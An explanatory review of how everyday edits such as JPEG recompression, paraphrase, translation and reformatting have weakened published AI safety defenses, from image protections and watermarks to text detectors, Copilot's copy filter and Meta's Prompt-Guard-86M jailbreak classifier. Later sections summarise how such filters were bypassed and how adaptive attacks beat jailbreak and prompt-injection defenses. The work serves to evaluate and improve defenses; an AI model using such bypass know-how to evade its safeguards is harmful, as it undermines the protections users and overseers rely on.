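# How often simple input transformations have broken published AI safety defenses

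## What counts as a simple transformation and as a broken defense

PhotoGuard, a program from 2023, adds faint noise to a photograph so that an AI image model cannot edit it convincingly. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein, 2023) showed that the model could edit these photographs once they were resaved as JPEG files.

AI safety defenses are technical measures that stop people from misusing AI systems or help others recognize what those systems have made. They include image protections such as PhotoGuard, hidden marks in AI output, detectors of AI-made content, and filters that keep chatbots from answering dangerous requests. Researchers publish new ones steadily. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) counted more than 30 papers in leading venues since 2024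 on protecting images with added perturbations. Other researchers test the defenses, and some report breaking one with an everyday edit.

Any count of these failures depends on the definitions of "simple transformation" and "broken." A simple transformation changes an input but keeps its meaning or appearance, and it requires no knowledge of how the defense works. "Broken" is harder to define because people use it for at least three different outcomes.

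### The four families of defense

A protective perturbation is faint noise added to an image to stop AI models from copying, editing or learning from it. These perturbations are offered as protection to artists and to people who post pictures of themselves. One version of PhotoGuard changes each pixel by no more than a fixed amount, so that the model's encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, encodes the photograph almost as if it were plain grey. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, aims to keep models from imitating an artist's style. Its developers state that screenshots, cropping, noise filters, resizing, compression, smoothing and added noise do not break it, but they warn that a future algorithm could.

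Watermarks are hidden signals in AI-generated text or images that let software recognize them later. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes one for text. A language model often has several equally good next words, and a random number normally decides between them. The watermark replaces that number with one that depends on a secret key and the previous few words, so whoever holds the key can check whether a passage follows the pattern. Watermarks are meant to serve readers, platforms and regulators. The EU's AI Act has required new generative systems to mark their output since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) specifies what the marks should withstand.

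Detectors judge whether an AI made a piece of content from the content alone. They have no watermark key, so they look for traces such as phrases that language models overuse. Their makers offer teachers, editors and platforms a way to check any text or picture, even if the company behind the model did not cooperate, which a watermark cannot do. The Code's drafters did not consider detectors mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements, and left them optional.

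Safety filters are classifiers that block harmful requests to a model or harmful answers from it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline such requests. Developers use both to assure the public, customers and governments that a chatbot will not help with, say, building a weapon. An attacker trying to defeat a watermark alters the marked item, while one trying to get past a filter alters the request and leaves the filter unchanged.

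### The transformations

| Transformation | What happens to the input |
|---|---|
| JPEG recompression | Saving the image again discards fine detail, more of it at lower quality settings |
| Blur | A filter averages neighbouring pixels |
| Noise | Random variation shifts the pixel values |
| Crop | The borders disappear |
| Resize | Software recomputes the picture at another size |
| Screenshot | The device saves what the screen shows as a new file, without the old file's metadata |
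| Paraphrase | Someone, or a model, rewords whole sentences |
| Translation | The text moves into another language, sometimes there and back |
| Synonym swaps | Single words give way to near-equivalents |
| Spacing and characters | Spaces or letters come and go, or look-alike letters from another alphabet replace the originals |

The strength of an edit matters as much as its type. *SpecGuard* (2025), which presents an image watermark, reports tests with rotations of 9 to 45 degrees, crops of 10 to 50% and blurs of 4 to 20 pixels. A picture that has lost half its area no longer "keeps its look" in any useful sense, so a failure under a mild edit counts for more than one under a harsh edit.

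### Four levels of effort

At the lowest level, the change happens without any intent to attack, as when a platform re-encodes an upload or a user shares a screenshot. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, point out that such handling strips or invalidates the signed record of origin attached to a file, and that a watermark in the pixels is one way to recover it. On devices that save screenshots as JPEG, taking one can also recompress the picture.

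A one-step edit is a deliberate change that requires only an ordinary tool, such as cropping or blurring a photograph or replacing some letters in an essay. At the next level up, a person uses an off-the-shelf AI model, such as a chatbot to reword the essay or an image model to redraw the photograph from a one-line instruction.

The highest level is an attack tailored to the defense. LightShed, a 2025 attack on image protections, trains a network on pairs of clean and protected pictures to extract and subtract the added noise. This requires access to the protection tool, so LightShed does not count as a simple transformation. Tailored attacks serve as a point of comparison for simpler ones.

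A one-step edit can also be a tailored attack. Pleimling and colleagues nearly erased VINE, an image watermark from 2025, by cropping 0.7% of each picture and resizing the rest. They chose the crop after noticing that VINE's traces gather at the edges, and they class it as specific to that scheme. But the crop is still a one-step edit to carry out, and someone trimming a photograph for other reasons could make it without knowing anything about VINE.

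Researchers disagree about whether regeneration, which means passing an image through a generative model, counts as a simple transformation. Typically the model compresses the image into an internal code, adds some noise and draws the image again, so every pixel is new. Pleimling and colleagues count this as simple because it requires no knowledge of the protection. They ran the same procedure against six schemes and consider it within reach of a low-skilled attacker. Watermark benchmarks mostly classify regeneration separately. *WAVES* (2024) lists rotation, cropping, erasing, brightness, contrast, blur, noise and JPEG compression as distortions and puts regeneration in a separate class. *WARP* (2026), by Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, does the same and notes that regeneration often changes the image significantly.

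Regeneration meets the "keeps its look" condition for some images but not others. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, Pleimling and colleagues scored face photographs regenerated with one model at 0.937, just below the 0.947 for plain smoothing. In a test on another watermark, a different model reached only 0.775, and OpenAI's image model returned a white tiger with a crown that was recognizably the same idea as the original but a slightly different picture.

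The EU Code is also inconsistent about regeneration. It treats regeneration as malicious behavior but lists paraphrasing and repeated translation, the closest equivalents for text, among "typical processing operations". A count that pools regeneration with screenshots will mislead whichever classification is right, which is the main reason to keep off-the-shelf models as a separate level.

### How researchers score a defense

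Detectors and watermark readers typically give each item a score and report an AI origin when the score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 human-written and 1,000 AI-written essays, and the threshold flags 10 of the human ones. The false-positive rate is 1%. If the same threshold flags 850 of the AI essays, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is 85%. If a chatbot then paraphrases the AI essays and the detector flags only 300 of them, the detection rate drops to 30%. A two-sided test would also paraphrase the human essays before comparing.

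AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random AI-made item above a random human-made one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has one million (1,000 × 1,000) pairs of one AI essay and one human essay. If the AI essay scores higher in 970,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.97.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most AI essays at the threshold a school would use. Suppose the 300 paraphrased essays that still exceed the threshold outscore all 1,000 human essays, and the 700 missed essays score just below the threshold but above the 990 human essays that the detector did not flag. The AI essay then scores higher in 300,000 + 693,000 = 993,000 of the 1,000,000 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.993 even though the detector misses 70% of the AI essays. Abud and colleagues prefer the detection rate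 at a low, fixed false-positive rate because false alarms are harmful.

Papers fix the false positive rate at different values. Pleimling and colleagues, following the original papers for each scheme, used 1% for one watermark, 0.1% for VINE and 0.001% for a third. An 80% detection rate means something different at each of these values, so the detection rates should not be ranked together.

A paper may calculate its false-positive rate instead of measuring it. Abud and colleagues assume that each bit read from an unmarked image behaves like a fair coin flip, so an unmarked image would match all of a ten-bit message about 0.1% of the time (1 in 1,024). Kazempourradi and colleagues instead ran watermark readers on unmarked images. The built-in detector of TrustMark, a family of image watermarks, reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3% of them, depending on the variant. With a false-positive rate that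 high, detecting a mark after compression is weak evidence that the mark survived.

The usual measure for safety filters and refusal training is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the defense fails to stop the forbidden outcome. If a model refuses 200 harmful requests in English but answers 50 of them after translation, the attack success rate is 25%. When a test includes only requests the model refused before the transformation, or only images that were successfully protected, the rate starts at zero, so the final rate measures the failures the transformation added.

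### Three meanings of "broken"

In the strictest sense, a defense breaks when it fails a transformation that its authors said it survives. Glaze lists seven edits as harmless to its protection, a claim specific enough for outsiders to refute. The PRC watermark for AI-generated images nearly meets this definition of broken. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024), which introduced the watermark, tested its robustness to regeneration with image-compression networks, among other attacks, and Pleimling and colleagues say it has a record of resisting such removal. When they ran an attack of this type, detection fell from 100% to 31%. Differences in settings between the two tests could explain some of that drop, so calling a defense broken in this sense requires comparing the original claim with the new test.

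Whether a defense counts as broken can depend on which of the developer's commitments it is judged against. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that heavy editing, paraphrase or translation may leave no detectable watermark, so the company has told its users that paraphrasing can remove it. But Anthropic has also signed the EU Code, which asks that marks withstand paraphrasing as far as technically feasible, so the same result may fall short of that commitment.

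A defense can also fail against a transformation that its developers never tested. Such a failure shows that the testing was incomplete, but it doesn't make the developers' claims false. PhotoGuard's developers, for example, had cautioned that transformations might weaken it. In other cases, developers may have tested a type of transformation but not at every relevant strength. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, Glaze's developers tested JPEG compression at only three quality settings, between 10 and 20 on a scale that runs to 100. Compression that heavy may damage a picture so much that no model could learn the style from it, whether or not the picture was protected. Sandoval-Segura's team argues for testing settings from 65 to 95, where the picture stays good and an imitator would actually work.

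Finally, "broken" may only mean weakened. After regeneration with an off-the-shelf model, the VINE watermark remained detectable in 87.8% of images at a 0.1% false-positive rate, down from 100%. After the 0.7% crop, it was detectable in 6.6%. Both results count as failures in some tables, but only the crop makes the watermark useless.

How much a defense can weaken before it counts as broken depends on whom it serves. A platform that scans millions of images might accept missing an eighth of them. For UnGANable, which is meant to protect people from deepfakes of their faces, Pleimling and colleagues argue that any attack success rate above zero is unacceptable, because each success exposes a particular person. They found that light smoothing alone let an attacker recover a matching face from 63% of the protected images.

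### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a defense against a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to that defense. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defense, usually over many attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model, and prompt injections, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. Two of the defenses, which are meant to keep a model focused on the user's task, let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

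A list of simple transformations is a weak, static test. Failing it is strong evidence against a defense, since the attacker needed neither skill nor knowledge, but a pass reveals little about what a determined person could do. Kazempourradi and colleagues state the same limit for their watermark results, which cover whether a watermark survives ordinary distribution, not whether it is secure against a motivated adversary.

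Attackers have an even greater advantage against image protections than against chatbot filters. A chatbot's operator can patch a filter the day after someone defeats it, but an artist can't update copies of a protected picture that other people have downloaded. The protection on those copies must therefore resist every method invented later. Glaze's developers strengthened the tool after outside researchers published a successful attack in June 2024, but the update could not reach copies that had already been downloaded.

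## Why an edit that keeps the meaning can remove a protection

Image protections, watermarks and detectors mostly depend on details that people do not notice. A protective perturbation has to be faint enough that people will still post the picture. A text watermark relies on choices between words that fit the sentence about equally well. Detectors add nothing to the content, but they look for small regularities that readers miss. Compression and rewriting change these details. JPEG saves space by discarding what viewers are unlikely to miss, and a paraphraser swaps one adequate word for another. This explanation does not cover safety filters, which hide nothing in the input.

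Some text watermarks tie each word choice to the few words before it. Replacing one word breaks the match with the watermark's pattern at that position and at the next few, so a thorough paraphrase leaves few matching stretches.

A detector can also rely on a signal that is only loosely connected to who wrote the text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The rate fell to 11.6% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, even though an AI had now worked on them. Several early detectors relied on how predictable a text is to a language model, and the richer vocabulary made the essays less predictable.

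### What JPEG rounds away

JPEG software cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern's coefficient measures its strength in the block. The software divides each coefficient by a number called the quantization step, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. To display the picture, it multiplies the stored number by the step. Lower quality settings use larger steps, and fine patterns usually get larger steps than coarse ones.

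Suppose the step is 16 and a protective perturbation adds 4 to a coefficient.

| Coefficient | Divided by 16 | Rounded | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.13 | 3 | 48 |
| 50 + 4 = 54 | 3.38 | 3 | 48 |
| 55 | 3.44 | 3 | 48 |
| 55 + 4 = 59 | 3.69 | 4 | 64 |

The first coefficient comes back as 48 with or without the perturbation, so the perturbation is gone. The second comes back as 48 without the perturbation and 64 with it, so a change of 4 has grown to 16.

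Coefficients from 40 to 56 round to 48. When the perturbation adds 4, only those above 52 pass 56 and round to a higher value. If coefficients were spread evenly across that range, a quarter of the changes would survive at four times their size and the rest would disappear. Which changes survive depends on the picture, so the pattern the designer computed is left distorted. Less survives in the fine patterns, because most of their coefficients in ordinary photographs are close to zero and still round to zero after the addition.

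A perturbation of 16 or more always changes the stored number. A designer can therefore help a perturbation survive by making it stronger, but this also makes it more visible. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested how strength affects survival for an earlier, related kind of perturbation, noise that makes an image classifier name the wrong object. On clean photographs, the classifier gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. Noise that shifted each color value by 1 on a scale of 255 cut that label's average probability to below 0.15, and saving the noisy picture as a JPEG at quality 75 raised it to just over 0.4. When the noise shifted values by 5 or 10, JPEG compression barely helped.

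Dziugaite and colleagues also took the changes that JPEG had made to each picture, scrambled their positions and added them to the noisy picture instead of compressing it. The classifier still misclassified the pictures, so JPEG must be removing something specific, not just adding a random disturbance of the same size. One possibility is that the noise pushes a picture outside the set of images that JPEG can represent, and compression pulls it back. The team considered this consistent with their results for small perturbations but did not claim to have explained them.

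The loss of fine detail may not fully explain why JPEG compression defeats PhotoGuard. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that JPEG worked but Gaussian blur, which also suppresses fine patterns, did not. Because blur destroys much of the picture's content as well, the comparison doesn't show which part of the perturbation matters most.

### Who moves last

A designer who expects people to save pictures as JPEGs can choose a perturbation to suit. Planning for tools that do not exist yet is harder. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem for Fawkes and LowKey, two programs that perturb a person's photographs so that a face-recognition model trained on them should fail to recognize that person in ordinary ones.

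Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest as a game in rounds. In each round, the user posts newly perturbed pictures and a company collects them to train its model. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the user cannot change pictures the company already has. If the company later finds a training method that resists the perturbations of two years ago, it can train on the old pictures alone. Faces change slowly enough that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognize that person at 30, so better perturbations on new pictures don't help. The researchers therefore expect no arms race in which each side keeps adapting to the other.

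The company can also defeat the protection without studying the perturbation, by waiting for a newer face-recognition model. Fawkes, released in July 2020, was ineffective against MagFace, a model published in March 2021. LowKey, released in January 2021, failed against a recognizer that the researchers built from CLIP, an OpenAI image model released the same month. A company unwilling to wait can run the public tool on its own pictures and train a model to treat the original and altered versions as the same face. Secret randomness for each user might prevent this training from working, but the company could still wait for a newer model.

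The argument's two premises are that old pictures stay useful and that recognition keeps improving. Both are reasonable for faces. They rule out a permanent guarantee, but a user can't infer from them whether a particular protection will last six months or ten years. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the fact that people can see what a protected picture shows. Human vision is therefore already a method of recovering the content, and the protection works only while software lacks an equivalent. Their argument proves that a method exists but doesn't show how much effort it would take to build one in software.

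Watermarks share part of this problem because a developer can improve the software that reads them but cannot strengthen the marks in images already in circulation. By contrast, the maker of a detector can retrain it against a new paraphraser and scan old texts again.

### Optimizing against a set of edits

For edits that designers can foresee, there is a standard method called Expectation over Transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it to make noise that fools a classifier even after someone rotates or rescales the picture. The designer looks for the perturbed picture x′ that maximizes

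E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original picture, t is a random edit from a chosen set T, and E is the average over those edits. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives the edited picture the wrong label y that the designer chose. The function d measures how different the two edited pictures look, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The software repeatedly samples some edits and makes a small change to the pixels to raise the average score. For a protective perturbation, a measure of how badly the image model performs replaces the first term.

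The method works well on the edits it includes. Athalye and colleagues applied it to 1,000 photographs, using a set T that combined rescaling, rotation, brightness changes, noise and shifts. The classifier gave the chosen wrong label after 96.4% of random edits from the same set. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized surface pattern, and the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

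The optimization averages only over edits in T, so it does nothing to preserve the effect under other edits, though the effect may happen to survive some of them. Even within T, an edit that makes up 2% of the samples can undo the perturbation every time while lowering the average by only two percentage points, and an attacker can use that edit alone.

Adding more edits to T generally requires a larger perturbation, but a protective perturbation must stay faint. JPEG is also difficult to include because the method must calculate how a small change in a pixel affects the result, and JPEG's rounding hides most small changes. Designers therefore substitute a smooth approximation. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, found that the method added little protection against JPEG and blur.

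### A ceiling on detecting AI text

For text detectors, the main theoretical limit comes from the overlap between what people write and what models write. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, it is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person writes the text and the probability that the model does. A TV of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and a TV of 1 means no text could come from both sources.

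Suppose AI and human essays differ only in how often they contain a certain phrase, which appears in 60% of the AI essays and 40% of the human ones. The share of essays with the phrase differs by 0.2, and so does the share without it, so the total variation distance (TV) is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys

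AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The proof uses the fact that TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. The detection rate also can't exceed 1, and averaging the lower of these two caps over all false-positive rates gives the formula.

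The cap on the detection rate is more useful to a school than the AUROC. At a 1% false-positive rate and a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, no detector can catch more than 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at the same false-positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89. Even the best detector may fall short of the AUROC ceiling. In the example with the phrase, it reaches only 0.60.

Paraphrasing changes the distribution of AI text. If the new text is closer to human writing, the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text falls, which lowers the upper limit on the performance of every possible detector. But a paraphraser with a distinctive style could move the text further from human writing and increase TV. An increase can be ruled out only when someone runs the same paraphraser on both human and AI texts, as in a two-sided test, because identical processing can never increase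 TV.

Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that detection will get harder as models improve, on the assumption that better models write more like people. Their evidence is thin. They compared GPT-2 models of four sizes with the kind of web text the models imitate. Since total variation distance (TV) over whole texts is impractical to compute, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Larger models came closer to the web text. But grouping words can only lower the measured distance, and today's chatbots receive further training in how to answer, which could widen the gap or narrow it. Schnell also points out that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild in an exam and a novelist revising a paragraph write differently, so TV depends on which writer and which model one compares.

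In the main reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accept the formula but dispute the pessimistic conclusion. They observe that a detector can often judge many samples from one source together, such as all the posts from a social media account. In the example, a guess based on one essay is right 60% of the time. With 25 independent essays from the same source, guessing "AI" whenever more than half contain the phrase is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 essays, about 98%.

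More generally, Chakraborty and colleagues find that the number of samples needed for a target AUROC of A scales with

(1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − A))

Halving the total variation (TV) distance quadruples the number of samples needed for detection. Detection requires still more samples because sentences within one text depend on each other. In one experiment, judging two samples instead of one raised a simple classifier's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. In another, paraphrasing reduced detection performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect than shorter ones.

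This reply helps a platform more than a teacher, because a platform may have hundreds of posts from one account, while a teacher often has only one essay. The calculation also assumes that the same source wrote all the posts. Schnell notes that extra text never makes the ideal detector worse, but the error need not approach zero if the added sentences carry no new evidence.

### Proofs that watermarks are removable

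A watermark avoids the overlap problem by making AI output different from human work, so the total variation distance (TV) between them can be close to 1. But in *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under two assumptions, an attacker can undo that difference even without the secret key or any knowledge of the scheme.

The attack assumes that the attacker can judge whether a response to a prompt is as good as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make random changes that preserve quality at least some fixed share of the time, and that repeated changes can lead from any good response to any other. For text, the attacker can have a small language model replace a few words, keep the change if the quality holds, and otherwise discard it and try another.

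After enough steps, the response is close to a random draw from all the good responses, and the secret key doesn't affect where the process ends. A detector with a low false-positive rate flags few responses produced without the key, so it will probably miss this one. If the false-positive rate is 10% and changes keep the quality half the time, the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about 45%. This is half of 90% because the basic version's assumptions cover only responses of at least median quality. Extending those assumptions to nearly all responses brings the success rate close to 90%.

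The number of steps needed depends on how quickly the output stops depending on the starting point, and the theorem gives no general figure for this. The assumption that good responses connect to each other can also fail. If a prompt has only one correct answer, the process has no other good response to move to. Zhang and colleagues reply that such an answer leaves no room for a watermark either. This is convincing when there is only one good answer, but less so when there are a few that are widely separated.

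The process preserves quality but may change the meaning. It can turn an essay into a different one that would earn the same grade, so the attack goes beyond a simple transformation. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a faithful paraphrase removes every watermark. It also doesn't rule out what Zhang and colleagues call weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes. Unigram, one of the text watermarks they removed, provably withstands a limited number of word edits, but their attack isn't restricted to that number.

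*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes regeneration, which converts a watermarked image into another representation, adds random noise and rebuilds the image. It defines a watermark as invisible if the distance between the original and watermarked images, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, is at most some small value Δ.

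The original and marked pictures are close together, so enough noise makes their noisy versions nearly indistinguishable. Rebuilding the picture cannot restore a difference that the noise has erased, and no detector can exceed the limit the noise sets. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation twice the distance between the two representations, the total variation distance between the noisy versions is about 0.2. Even a detector given both the original and marked pictures would then catch only about 3% of marked images at a 1% false-positive rate.

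That much noise may be impractical. Suppose a watermark shifts each of the 786,432 color values in a 512 × 512 picture by 1% of the full range. The total distance is 0.01 × √786,432, or about 8.9. Noise of twice that size, added directly to the pixels, would be nearly 18 times the full color range and would leave no picture to rebuild. The guarantee is useful only if the conversion shrinks the watermark far more than it shrinks the picture. A neural network shrinks the watermark by different amounts in different images, though a researcher with both the marked and unmarked versions can estimate the amount. An attack can succeed with much less noise than the proof requires because real detectors do not have the unmarked original. Zhao and colleagues report removing 98% of the marks left by one scheme, RivaGAN, while keeping the pictures close to the originals.

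The proof doesn't cover watermarks that alter a picture's content, such as its layout, because these make the picture differ much more from the unmarked version. Zhao and colleagues found that one of them, Tree-Ring, resisted their attack better. They suggest pursuing this kind of watermark but concede that it is visible to some extent.

### What the theory leaves out

These results establish what is possible, but they don't give a failure rate. Calculating one would require quantities that are unknown for most defenses in use, such as the total variation distance between a chatbot's essays and those of a particular class, or the number of changes needed to remove a watermark. The proofs also don't distinguish a screenshot from an attack that takes thousands of steps. A watermark that is removable in principle can still survive every upload and crop in practice, which may be all a platform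 needs. Conversely, a detector whose theoretical performance limit is close to 1 may still be defeated by replacing a few words if its developers trained it only on unedited chatbot text.

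## Case reports of one defense and one everyday edit

Theory gives no failure rate, so the evidence has to come from tests of actual defenses. The smallest kind of evidence is a case report, which describes one failure in detail. Three well-known cases concern an image protection, a filter against copied text, and a filter against malicious prompts.

### PhotoGuard and JPEG

PhotoGuard works against Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that anyone can download. The model's encoder turns a photograph into a compact numerical code, the model reworks the code to fit a text instruction, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) described two ways to disrupt this process.

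The encoder method looks for a perturbation δ that minimizes

‖E(x + δ) − z‖²

Here x is the photograph, E is the encoder and z is the code of an unrelated target, such as a plain grey image. The software repeatedly adjusts the pixels to bring the photograph's code closer to z, while limiting the change in each color value to 16 on a scale of 255. The model then starts from a code close to z, but it still follows the text instruction. When Salman's team protected a photograph of two men and asked for a wedding, the model still drew two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws.

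The diffusion method targets the finished picture. It minimizes

‖f(x + δ) − y‖²

where f is the whole editing process and y is the picture that the designer wants the model to produce, again perhaps plain grey. In the wedding example, the suits disappeared. This method needs much more memory because the software has to trace each pixel's effect through the repeated steps of the process. Salman's team traced only a few of them.

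The team generated 60 edits and compared the results for protected and unprotected pictures. The average SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical, was 0.58 for the encoder method, 0.50 for the diffusion method, and 0.75 for random noise of the same strength. The perturbations therefore changed the edits more than random noise did, but a changed edit can still be convincing. The team also searched for a random starting point that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected picture, then reused it on the protected one. Using the same starting point makes the comparison fair, but someone misusing a photograph could try dozens of them.

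Salman and colleagues warned that cropping, filters or rotation might defeat the perturbation, but they did not report testing these edits. Sandoval-Segura's team tested several of them within months, using PhotoGuard's published code and the same image model.

| Edit to the protected picture | Could the model edit it convincingly afterwards? |
|---|---|
| JPEG, encoder method | Yes, starting somewhere between quality 95 and 85 |
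| JPEG, diffusion method | Yes, starting somewhere between quality 85 and 75 |
| Gaussian blur | No |
| Median blur | No, though the subject seemed to start returning at high strength |
| Rotation | No |
| Horizontal flip | No |

Editing still worked at JPEG quality 65, the lowest setting of interest. In one example, the model placed a dog in heavy rain about as well as it had with the unprotected photograph. JPEG's rounding discards or distorts much of the perturbation, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suspect that the encoder responds to a picture and its perturbation in much the same way after they are rotated or flipped.

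Salman's team had named rotation as a threat but not JPEG, so their list was a poor guide to what would work. That summer, about three months after the JPEG result appeared, MIT EECS's *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation* still listed noise, cropping and rotation as the ways to attack PhotoGuard.

The evidence for the JPEG result is a handful of example images with no success rate, so a reader can't tell how often compression would work. The evidence for the null results is just as thin, since the blur and rotation tests reused the dog prompt. The perturbations also came from 40 rounds of adjustment, compared with 200 in the original paper, so they may not have been the strongest that PhotoGuard could produce. Sandoval-Segura's team nevertheless concluded that imperceptible perturbations of any kind are so far inadequate where the stakes are high. That claim is too broad to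 be supported by tests of two methods from one program, and it depends mostly on the team's argument about human vision.

Their criticism that Glaze's developers tested only very heavy JPEG compression is better supported. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, reports that artists rated the protection successful more than 87.4% of the time after the imitator compressed the pictures. But the artists also counted poor-quality imitations as successes. The developers tried to correct for this by running the imitations through software that restores quality, and the success rate stayed above 85.3%. This supports the developers' case a little, but a better test would also have artists rate imitations of unprotected art that had been compressed equally heavily.

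Designers have since treated JPEG as a known problem. *DCT-Shield* (2025), which presents a newer protection, lists the visible noise needed to survive JPEG as one of the main shortcomings of earlier methods. PhotoGuard is also dated because it needs access to the inner workings of the image model, and *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that users can reach most of the strongest editors only through an online interface.

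### A filter for exact copies

Language models memorize and can reproduce some of their training text, which creates privacy and copyright problems. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that Copilot would still supply a famous function if the surrounding code used a different comment style or French variable names.

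The filter sometimes failed even when nobody tried to disguise the text. When the researchers gave Copilot passages that appear many times in public data, it continued some of them with small errors in spelling or capitalization, and these near-copies passed the filter. Other near-copies that passed differed from the originals only in whitespace, although GitHub stated in its documentation that the filter ignored whitespace. The researchers guessed that Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces.

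GitHub had not published the details of its filter, so Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one, called MemFree, and tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data. As the model writes, MemFree blocks any token (a word or part of one) that would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data, and the model has to use another. MemFree looks up these runs in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a run it contains but occasionally flags one it doesn't. To save space, the researchers indexed only runs that occur at least ten times.

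Without MemFree, the largest model tested reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly. With it, the number fell to 4, all of them too rare to be in the index. The model still produced near-copies. After nine memorized tokens, it might write "&" for "and", or misspell a word, and then continue with the memorized passage.

MemFree did reduce copying overall, and passages that the model would have reproduced closely came out less similar on average. To see how much an exact-match rule misses, the researchers also counted near-copies from models without a filter, using a cutoff of 0.75 on BLEU, a 0-to-1 score for shared word sequences. In the worst case, including near-copies doubled the count of memorized passages, so even a perfect filter for exact copies would have missed half of them. The researchers chose the cutoff by looking at examples and warn that it may count too many passages or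 too few.

Disguising a prompt can make a model less likely to reproduce the original text. The researchers gave two versions of GPT-3 the openings of 42 open-source licenses. The newer version continued 30 of them almost word for word when the opening was unchanged, 25 when it was in lower case and 13 when it was in capitals. The older version continued 23, 14 and 1. Neither had a filter like Copilot's, but the output copied the style of the prompt, so a filter that looks for identical characters would have let much of it through.

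This case supports a broader conclusion than the PhotoGuard one. MemFree stopped practically every exact copy, so careless engineering can't explain the leak. The rule itself is too narrow because it blocks identical strings but not nearly identical ones, and any filter built on it has the same flaw. Widening the rule is difficult because it would interfere with even more legitimate writing. In two collections of reference summaries, one of scientific papers and one of legislation, more than 86% of the texts already contained at least one run that MemFree would block.

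### Prompt-Guard-86M

In July 2024 Meta released a small classifier that screens text for jailbreaks and prompt injections before it reaches a chatbot. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the filter's documentation, says it was trained on a large collection of attacks. Later that month, Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence found that a trivial formatting change cut the filter's detection of malicious prompts from 100% to 0.2%. After the change, the filter caught one of the 450 prompts tested, according to SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*.

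The drop is large, but the starting figure of 100% is limited evidence of how well the filter worked, because all 450 prompts were malicious and a filter that flags everything would also catch them all. Meta later tested this version on a private benchmark that included harmless prompts. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts, the filter caught only 21.2% of attacks, despite an AUROC of 0.987. The two tests used different prompts, so their figures can't be combined. Still, an operator who could tolerate few false alarms may have had much less protection to lose than the 100% figure suggests.

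Priyanshu's result also concerns only the filter. ChatGPT and Claude could read a reformatted prompt, but SC Media reported that both refused to comply with it. Anyone could repeat the edit, but finding it took some expertise. Robust Intelligence found it by comparing the filter with the public language model that Meta had built it from.

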